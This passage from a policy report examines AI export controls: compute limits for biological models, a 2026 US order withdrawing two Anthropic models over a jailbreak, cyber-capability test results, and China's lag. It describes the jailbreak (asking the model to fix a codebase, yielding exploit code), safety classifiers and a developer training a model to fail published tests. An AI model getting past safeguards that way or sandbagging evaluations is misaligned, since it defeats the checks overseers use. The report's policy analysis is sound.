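| Evo 2, largest version | Genomes | about 2.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 86 days |
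| DeepSeek-V3 | Language | about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 127 days |

All of the biological models could be trained under the limit within three months. These times are somewhat optimistic, because many biological models use the hardware less efficiently than language models. Training xTrimoPGLM took more than five months on 768 A100s, which works out to about 18 per cent of the chips' peak performance. At that efficiency, Evo 2 would take a little over six months.

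By the middle of 2023, a Chinese developer had used that cluster of A100s to train a protein model with 100 billion weights. The cluster had an aggregate TPP of about 3.8 million, less than a third of the limit, so the 2026 rule would let the developer rent the same hardware without a licence.

The largest biological models come close to V3 in training compute, so some biological models do need large clusters. But a model's training compute is a poor guide to how useful it is for a particular purpose. Evo 2 used about 40 times as many operations as AlphaFold 3, yet it does not replace AlphaFold 3 for predicting how a drug attaches to a protein. The two cannot be ranked on a single scale, whereas most language models can be ranked fairly well that way.

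Running these models takes far less computing power than training them. AlphaFold 3 can run on a single data-centre chip, and a standard server with eight H100s has about 1 per cent of the aggregate TPP that the rule allows. If the developer has published the weights, users can run the model without training one themselves, so the limit matters only for models that are closed or do not exist yet.

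### A risk index for biological tools

In *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Halstead argues that most biological tools present limited risks but that some could be more dangerous than chatbots. A chatbot mainly helps untrained people find and use what experts already know, while a design tool could help experts make something worse than any known disease. Halstead proposes that governments regularly review published research to identify tools with worrying abilities, since testing a tool by trying to produce something dangerous with it would itself be a risk.

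In 2025 the research organisation RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published an index of this kind. As Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe explains in Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, the team worked in stages:

1. It defined eight categories of tool, such as protein engineering, vaccine design and the automation of experiments.
2. It found 1,131 tools, mostly by searching the scientific literature, and also by asking experts.
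3. It narrowed these to 367 that might have leading capabilities, and then to 57 that covered a range of tasks and designs.
4. It rated each of the 57 on the abilities that someone could misuse and on how mature and available it was, and combined the ratings into one score.

RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rates 13 of the 57 tools "Red", the highest level of concern, and 15 "Amber", which calls for a case-by-case assessment. The other 29 needed no immediate action. According to *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), which summarises an international report on AI safety, 61.5 per cent of the Red tools were fully open, which means that anyone can download, change and run 8 of them.

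The 13 tools rated Red are about a quarter of the 57 assessed, but the team picked those 57 for their advanced capabilities, so the share is not representative of all biological tools. The 13 are about 1 per cent of the 1,131 tools the team found. A Red rating means that a tool deserves urgent attention and is not an estimate of the probability that anyone will cause harm with it. Still, the ratings depend on what a tool can do and who can get it, and neither depends closely on the computing power used in training. Zakaria says that many biological tools need only modest computing and openly available data, and that they often escape controls on hardware. Developers in 24 countries made the 57 tools, so restricting one country's access to chips would not affect most of the field.

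### The lower limit of 2023

The US government once set a separate threshold for biology. An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10<sup>23</sup>, a thousand times lower. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

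Even the lower threshold covered very few models. Halstead, writing while the order was in force, counted three publicly known models above 10<sup>23</sup>: xTrimoPGLM, ESM3 and Galactica. Presumably only ESM3 may have been subject to the reporting requirement, because xTrimoPGLM was Chinese and Galactica, a model from Meta, was trained mainly on scientific papers. AlphaFold 3 was at about half the threshold. Evo 2 would have exceeded it, but was released a month after the order was revoked.

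The order required developers to report, but not to obtain a licence. A tenant at the limit of the 2026 rule reaches 10<sup>23</sup> operations in about four days.

### What a stricter limit would catch

The rule's stated target is companies that train or run advanced general models, and the limit works as intended for the largest of those. BIS can therefore argue that the rule was never meant to stop biological models. But BIS also gives the development of "more effective weapons of mass destruction" as a reason for the rule. If that includes biological weapons, the limit covers only the part of the danger that comes from large general models.

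That part may grow. Biological tools are hard to use without scientific and programming skills, and Halstead expects general-purpose AI to lower this barrier by choosing the right tool, running it and explaining the results. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, similarly suggests that AI agents may work with biological tools or even do some of the tools' work. A rule that delays a rival's best language models could therefore also delay the most capable combinations of language models and biological tools. But it would do little against a small team, which could combine a published language model with published biological tools on a few servers.

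A limit that restricted the biological models themselves would have to be extremely low. To stretch AlphaFold 3's training to a year at 40 per cent efficiency, a government would have to limit the developer to about 4.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. That is an aggregate TPP of about 70,000, or between four and five H100s, which is less than one standard server. Hospitals, universities and drug companies routinely use more than that. BIS would have to process licence applications for much harmless research, and the limit would still not cover AlphaGenome.

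It could instead set a low limit only for biological work, as the 2023 order did. The exemption for recommender systems is a precedent for treating tenants differently according to what they do. But the operator of a data centre would then have to find out whether a tenant was training on protein sequences, and many tenants encrypt their data or refuse to let the operator inspect it. Such a limit would also treat a model for designing industrial enzymes the same as one that predicts how a virus might change.

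### Data, access and DNA synthesis

Other safeguards target dangerous uses more directly. For example, developers can leave certain data out of training, as Evo 2's developers did with viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. This made the model much worse at handling those viruses. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that users can undo this kind of protection in an open model by training it further. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* cites a finding that only 3 per cent of 375 biological tools had any safeguards.

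NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, proposes managed access, in which a developer rates the risk of each tool and checks who is asking before granting use of the riskier ones. This preserves most of the scientific benefit, but developers cannot recall tools they have already published. Managed access also conflicts with normal practice in the field because, as Halstead observes, researchers normally share their models openly.

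Export controls can also restrict data. In January 2025, BIS began requiring licences for certain laboratory instruments that measure cells and proteins in great detail, partly because the data they produce could help a rival train biological design tools. The restriction targets the supply of new data, which may be scarcer in biology than computing power. It does not affect the large public databases that most current models were trained on.

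Even a very capable model produces only a design. Someone still has to turn it into a physical substance, often by ordering synthetic DNA from a company. Halstead and CSIS both want stronger oversight of these companies, which can check each order against known dangerous sequences before filling it. Screening applies whatever model the customer used, if any, so it does not depend on estimates of training compute. It also needs regular improvement. Zakaria reports that Microsoft researchers found designs that existing screening software failed to recognise, and that the software's developers then updated their methods.

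The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, attributes the risk to the combination of advanced AI models, biological data and manufacturing, which favours controls at several of these points. Screening is probably the most useful of them against small groups, which depend on commercial suppliers, but it is much less useful against a government, which can make DNA in its own laboratories. The chip rules mainly target a government, but neither screening nor the 12,000,000 limit would do much to keep biological models from a state programme that already has scientists, data and a few hundred chips.

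## Anthropic's models in June 2026: an export control on the model itself

Limits on chips, rented computing and training compute restrict what a developer needs to make a model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department instead restricted two finished models because of what it believed people could do with them. It required the American company Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone. Approved organisations regained access to Mythos 5 in late June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

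### The models and the letter

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their own systems first. On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners and put a second successor, Fable 5, on general sale with safeguards against dangerous hacking requests.

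Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, reconstruct what happened next. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they sent him to the Treasury secretary. The next day the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the flaw or withdraw the models. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick followed just after 5 pm, and by 10 pm both models were offline.

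Commerce imposed the control through an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence. Nvidia received one for the H20 in April 2025, and Just Security, an online law journal, notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chip-making equipment. Anthropic's licence requirement covered every country and every foreign national, including its foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so Americans lost access too.

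Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. One is a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Freifeld, who saw the letter, reports for Reuters that Lutnick warned of such users in China and Russia.

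Neither ground fits easily. The government used a power aimed at the intelligence services of a few countries to support a worldwide restriction. It also had to treat using a model over the internet as an export, contrary to BIS's earlier rulings on remote access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a prompt and receives an answer without seeing the model's weights or code. BIS's entry for model weights, 4E091, did not help the government, because the department had promised not to enforce it and it did not cover online access. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

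### The evidence

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the concern, and officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. The technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The Amazon researchers used it to get the model to identify several vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

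Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit demonstration.

Anthropic had a strong stake in this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported its position in an open letter. The 1995 supercomputer study held that a government can only restrict what a determined buyer cannot get elsewhere. If the result is right, the control fails that condition. Kimi K2.7 is the hardest case to reconcile with the control, because a Chinese intelligence service would hardly need Fable 5 for something a Chinese model can do.

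Officials may have been worried about more than the jailbreak itself. One minor jailbreak suggests there may be worse ones, and the model behind Fable 5's safeguards was very good at hacking. Herrera and Nolan also cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had shown the government a list of 111 organisations that would get access to Mythos, many of them abroad, and later added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The letter's warning about diversion fits this dispute better than it fits the jailbreak.

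Earlier in the year, the administration had already blacklisted Anthropic as a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. A person close to the company told Freifeld that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. But the administration says Anthropic failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised the problem, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

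### How the models came back

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. He cited BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

The known technical change was to the safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors conversations and blocks certain requests. It stops the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both the old and new ones extraordinarily strong. If the Center did find the old safeguards that strong, the order is harder to explain.

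Anthropic also promised to look for security risks, work with the government on release standards, and report malicious activity. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal.

### GPT-5.6 and the voluntary framework

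OpenAI had planned a general release of GPT-5.6, but officials asked it to wait. On 26 June it released the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company as saying it did not think such a process "should become the long-term default". The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, according to an Axios report cited in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. But a White House official denied that the government approves private releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

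Officials were designing a voluntary system at the time. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, asks developers to give the government up to 30 days with a new model before they release it to other trusted partners. The order covers models that show advanced hacking abilities in classified tests. The NSA runs these tests, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). The order states that it creates no licensing requirement.

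Officials finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports, citing people familiar with the framework, that it applies to closed American models with state-of-the-art scores on hacking benchmarks. Open-weight models from American companies are exempt, although no one can recall them once they are released.

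The Center for American Progress article, by Adam Conner, calls the result a licensing system in all but name. The think tank is a critic of the administration, but the description fits the summer of 2026 well, because a company that had just seen a competitor lose its best product for 18 days was hardly free to refuse a request. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted in October that the public still did not know which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

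Other parts of the story are also still secret:

- the technical evidence behind the order of 12 June;
- the exact terms of Anthropic's commitments;
- the tests the NSA uses and the score at which a model is covered;
- whether the government gave competing models the same tests in June.

In a letter of 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties asked about the last point (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). No such comparison has become public.

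### What a test of ability has to fix

The order named two products, so other companies could not tell from it whether their own models were too dangerous. A general rule would have to define the ability it restricts. It might require a licence for any model that takes over a particular simulated company network in at least two of ten attempts, with standard hacking tools, 100 million tokens per attempt and the safeguards switched off. Each of these conditions affects which models the rule covers.

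The choice of task matters most. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security testing company Irregular, gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 100 per cent on simulated network attacks and GPT-5.6 Sol 94 per cent. On a harder network built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. Almost any threshold on AISI's test would reliably separate the two models, but no threshold on Irregular's would.

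The rule also has to specify how large a budget the model gets during testing. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model could use up to 100 million tokens on each simulated attack, and its results were still improving at that limit. With a smaller budget, the same model would have appeared less capable.

The Amazon researchers tested Fable 5 with its safeguards on, which measures what an ordinary customer can do with the model. AISI tests with safeguards off, which gives a better idea of what someone could do with stolen weights or a very good jailbreak.

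The pass mark involves some arithmetic. Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, so a rule that required success in most attempts would not cover it. But an attacker can try again. At a success rate of 30 per cent, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is:

1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup> ≈ 83 per cent

Ten attempts are also too few to rule out an ability. A model that succeeds one time in ten will fail all ten 35 per cent of the time (0.9<sup>10</sup>), and the tester would record that it could not do the task.

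Definitions in words leave even more room for dispute. OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability "Critical" if, among other criteria, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets, while AISI thinks its own result supports the Critical rating. Both may be right, because they don't share a definition of "hardened".

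### The British results

AISI published the following results between April and December 2026. The May entry is from The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, and the December entry is from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

| Published | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April | Expert-level hacking exercises | Mythos Preview succeeds 73 per cent of the time |
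| April | The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended company network | Mythos Preview is the first model to take it over, in 3 of 10 attempts |
| April | Cooling Tower, an industrial network | Mythos Preview fails |
| May | All of AISI's attack simulations at the time | A newer Claude Mythos clears them all |
| December | Zero Energy, a network with stronger security | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra take it over in every completed run |

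AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the 32 steps of The Last Ones. Its designers put in weaknesses for an attacker to find, but they planted no such route in Zero Energy, so the models had to find their own. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168.

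These tests make attacks look easier than they are in practice. Neither network had defenders who could respond, and a setup error gave the models extra access to Zero Energy at the start. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra scored only 52 per cent at evading detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's score. But GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, so the improvement since April is far too large for these flaws to explain.

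In February AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, which would more than triple it between April and December. By May the best models were well ahead of that trend. The thresholds in 3A090 did not change during this time. A fixed chip limit can still make it harder for a rival to train such a model, but officials cannot infer from it how dangerous the newest models are.

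A limit on ability would also have become outdated quickly. If BIS had adopted The Last Ones as its test in April, the rule would have covered one model at first and presumably most new leading models by December. BIS would then have had to license all of them or choose a harder test, much as it repeatedly raised the limits on supercomputers.

### One model under two sets of safeguards

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's November 2026 announcement, their successors, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, also share an underlying model. Fable is on general sale with strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

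The two versions in each pair have the same training compute and can run on the same chips, so no threshold on TPP, memory bandwidth or training operations could separate them. Yet a Mythos customer can have the model build a working attack, while a Fable customer who asks for the same thing normally gets a refusal or an answer from a weaker model.

The difference comes largely from the classifiers, which Anthropic deliberately sets to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin. A minor jailbreak gets a user past the block only on requests within that margin. A universal jailbreak would unlock a whole class of dangerous abilities, and nobody had found one for Fable 5 by the end of June. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, are drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks. Its criteria would be how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds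 of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. The June jailbreak would score close to zero on the first criterion if Anthropic's comparison with other models is correct.

The capabilities available in a single product can also differ between users. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that the model refuses more kinds of request from accounts that OpenAI considers risky. It also reports that the model refused 91.5 per cent of requests in the company's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

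What to control therefore depends on the threat. Someone who stole Fable's weights would not get the classifiers that run beside them, so a rule on weights should treat Fable and Mythos alike, although a rule on online access could reasonably treat them differently. In June the government restricted both, then allowed access to Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, four days before Fable 5. This order makes sense only as a control on users, because Mythos went to organisations that officials had approved.

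### A test or a number

A model cannot be tested until it exists, and by then the developer may already have copies of a dangerous model. Testing before release prevents some of the harm, but it does not protect the weights from theft before then.

Limited jurisdiction is a greater weakness. Commerce could order Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, but it has no comparable power over the Chinese developer of Kimi K2.7. Chip thresholds, by contrast, affect Chinese developers before training begins. The June order mostly hurt Anthropic's customers, including foreign organisations that were using Mythos to repair their own software.

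A test covers only the abilities its designers thought of. Researchers at IAPS criticised the executive order for considering only hacking, when a model might also be dangerous by helping with biological weapons or speeding up AI research. A limit on computing power does not require anyone to list the dangers first, though it misses small specialised models.

Official discretion is a problem with both approaches. In September, Lutnick said of Anthropic, "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side", according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). An exporter cannot plan around a standard like that. Nvidia had a published threshold, and BIS still stopped sales of a chip designed to comply with it. But Nvidia could at least point to a public rule, which Anthropic never had.

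Publishing the test would reduce this discretion, but a developer who knew the exact tasks could train a model to fail them while keeping the underlying ability. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing the level of computing power or ability at which the government will review a model. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish technical thresholds in a temporary entry on its control list. The government would then use a number to select models for testing, as Heim and Koessler proposed. With such a threshold, Anthropic would have known in advance that Fable 5 needed a review, but not which result would lead officials to withdraw it.

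## The lag of Chinese models: what the thresholds achieve overall

The United States cannot withdraw a Chinese model as it withdrew Fable 5, so it relies mostly on limiting Chinese developers' computing power. This limit often does little to restrict a particular ability. Defenders of the controls reply that it does not have to match particular abilities, because its purpose is to slow Chinese AI as a whole. If it works, Chinese models should lag behind American ones. In most measurements from 2026, the lag is four to eight months.

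### Computing as a general input

Developers use computing power to train models, try out ideas, generate training data and serve customers. A government that limits computing power slows all of this without having to predict which abilities will be dangerous. An oil blockade similarly hinders an enemy's tanks, ships and aircraft all at once.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues set out the general argument in their 2024 paper *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They point out that physical chips are easy to count and that large clusters are hard to hide, because they fill whole buildings and use a lot of electricity. The supply is also concentrated. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them.

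On this view, a threshold can be technically imperfect and still work. Officials can license exports of a harmless chip that it covers, and BIS can amend the rule to cover a useful chip that it misses, as it did after Nvidia designed the H800. In the meantime, the rival pays more and waits longer. The weakness is the delay before an amendment, because chips delivered during that time keep working for years.

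In a 2023 paper, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown answered the objection that better algorithms make up for missing chips. They argued that a more efficient method brings an existing ability within reach of poorer developers but also lets the richest ones build something better, so a rival that catches up with last year's models is still behind the leader.

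### How long a lag to expect

The computing power used to train the leading models has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), from a research firm that follows China's economy, projects that without stricter enforcement the United States will have about six times as much computing power in 2027 as Chinese firms can use. If Chinese training runs are smaller in the same proportion, they will match an American run after:

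ln 6 ÷ ln 4.2 ≈ 1.25 years, or 15 months

The lag in ability should be shorter, because algorithms improve while the Chinese developers wait. If better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months, as the Institute for Law and AI's sources estimate, they add a factor of about 2.5 a year:

ln 6 ÷ ln (4.2 × 2.5) ≈ 0.76 years, or 9 months

This calculation is only a rough guide, because a Chinese company could put a larger share of its chips into a single training run or be slow to learn the new methods. But it helps explain why American companies do not pull away despite having far more resources, a puzzle raised in *GLM-5.3* (2026), an Interconnects newsletter article about a Chinese model. On these assumptions, doubling the gap in computing power adds only about three and a half months to the lag.

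### The measured gap

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since 2023, every model at the top of the index has come from an American company. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and it estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task:

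chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + 10<sup>(difficulty − ability) ÷ 400</sup>)

CAISI (2026) scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260, each give or take 28. On this scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier.

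The choice of tests matters much more than the statistical margin. The leading American models gained about 460 points in those eight months, so the 28-point margin corresponds to roughly two weeks of progress. But on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro matched American models that were only two months old. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, and developers cannot train for some of them because they are secret. CAISI is part of a government that wants to show an American lead, but other testers have reached similar figures.

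CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a stronger Chinese model, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking. Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, is also limited to hacking and covers Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3.

| Source | Chinese model | What it measures | Lag in months |
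|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Leading models since 2023 | General ability | 7 on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | about 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General ability | about 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | about 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

A lag measured in months also depends on how the analyst handles the time between releases. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, describes three options. The analyst can compare the Chinese model with the next American model above it, compare it with the next one below it, or fit a smooth line through each country's results and compare the lines.

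Epoch AI found in May 2026 that open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, had trailed closed models since January by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index. But it also finds that the leading models gain 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points equals nearly seven months of progress.

Some reports give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look small. Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7 per cent in April, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3 per cent and called it the lowest on record. The 2025 edition of the AI Index took its figure from a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. If the 2026 figure has the same basis, 2.7 per cent of a score of about 1,500 is about 40 points, and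 the American model would win about 56 per cent of the votes. Users who ask everyday questions may hardly notice a difference that is large on hard tasks.

The gap may soon widen. In November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind, under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on distillation. CNBC likewise reported that the gap could grow through 2027. A nine-month lag would be longer than the recent average but well within the range since 2023, so it would not by itself prove that the latest controls had worked.

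### The gap by field

If computing power matters equally for every ability, a general limit on it should delay them all by the same amount of time. The table compares CAISI's percentage scores for GLM-5.2 with those for GPT-5.5, which came out about two months earlier. The last column compares the models' odds of success, which are the share of tasks solved divided by the share not solved.

| Field | Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Ratio of odds |
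|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | ExploitBench | 21.4 | 40.7 | 2.5 |
| Hacking | CTF-Archive | 39.3 | 70.5 | 3.7 |
| Software | PortBench (secret) | 41.7 | 78.0 | 5.0 |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 75.3 | 81.0 | 1.4 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 74.5 | 79.0 | 1.3 |
| Science | GPQA Diamond | 91.4 | 95.5 | 2.0 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 98.6 | 100.0 | – |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 95.5 | 96.4 | 1.3 |
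| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 97.8 | 98.7 | 1.7 |

The gap is wide in hacking and on one of the software tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro also did poorly on abstract visual puzzles, scoring 46 per cent to GPT-5.5's 79. In science and mathematics the gap is small enough to be due to chance. Earlier evaluations found much the same. In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models were furthest behind in software engineering and hacking. Two months later, the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking solved 40 per cent of a set of hacking exercises, compared with 73.5 per cent for GPT-5, but CAISI found the two nearly level on a test of general knowledge.

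The mathematics tests use school competition problems, which are too easy to reveal a gap because both models solve nearly all of them. The leading American models now work on research mathematics. Of the two software tests, PortBench, which asks a model to rewrite a program in another language, is secret, while SWE-Bench Verified is public and widely used. Developers can tune a model to a public test, so the wide gap on PortBench is probably more accurate. Secrecy does not explain the gap in hacking, because both hacking tests are public.

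Measured in months, however, GLM-5.2 lagged less in hacking than in overall ability. CAISI found its hacking ability similar to that of a model from four months earlier, in February 2026, and its overall ability similar to that of a model from December 2025. American models had improved at hacking very quickly in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and OpenAI released GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 had caught up with the models from just before that jump, so it was far behind in score despite being only a few months behind. In British tests, the lag was four months on short exercises and nearly seven on a long simulated attack.

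Chinese developers soon narrowed this gap. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, took over the simulated network The Last Ones in one of ten attempts in July, three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. But Kimi K3 was much less reliable, completing an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It also never got full control of the target program in ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in about 20.

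GLM-5.3 followed in August. Z.ai reported that it scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 78.0 per cent. On a test of finding flaws rather than exploiting them, GLM-5.3 led slightly, 84.5 per cent to 83.8.

Lags of four to eight months across such different fields are broadly what a general limit on computing would produce. Similar lags would also appear if Chinese companies copied American methods after a few months, whatever chips they had.

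### Smuggled and rented chips

The lag reflects all the computing power that Chinese companies have, including chips that the thresholds were supposed to keep from them. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would power about a million H100s. That is more than two and a half times Egan and Sanders's estimate of China's own chip output for 2026.

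Trade statistics provide part of the evidence. By value, China reports importing 75 times as many servers from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. Some of this difference is normal, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them. A server that travels from Taiwan to China through Malaysia therefore counts as trade between the two only in China's figures. Many of these servers are ordinary and need no licence, but the average value of those shipped through Malaysia and Indonesia is $350,000 to $450,000, which points to AI servers.

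Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of this trade in 2026. At $400,000 per eight-chip server, that is about 220,000 chips, or 0.3 gigawatts. The public statistics therefore support only about a fifth of the total. The rest depends on the company's private data, and Nanos and colleagues believe the largest share was re-exported from the United States. At the end of November, White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett still spoke of tightening controls if officials confirmed that the most advanced chips had reached China.

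Chinese companies also rented restricted chips in other countries, which was mostly lawful until the November 2026 rule. The two channels can overlap. In November 2026, BIS added Megaspeed, a company under investigation over its Chinese customers, to a list of firms that need special licences.

Rhodium Group estimates that if the United States stopped smuggling, enforced the limit on renting and withdrew the H200 licences, its advantage in computing power in 2027 would double from 6 to 12 times. This implies that Chinese companies would otherwise get about half of their computing power through these channels. By the earlier calculation, closing them would lengthen the lag by three or four months.

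### Distillation and stockpiles

Chinese developers can also narrow the gap by training on the answers of American models, a method that chip thresholds do not restrict. In February 2026, Anthropic said that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with its models.

Distillation may also help explain why the gap varies by field. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a reason for Kimi K3's weak hacking results. American models refuse many requests to write attacks, so a developer abroad can collect fewer examples of attacks from them than solved mathematics problems.

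As tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, it matters how much of China's progress is homegrown and how much comes from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips or espionage. A developer that learns mainly from American models will stay a few months behind however fast those models improve, and its progress will slow if theirs does, but a developer whose progress is mostly homegrown will catch up whenever American companies pause.

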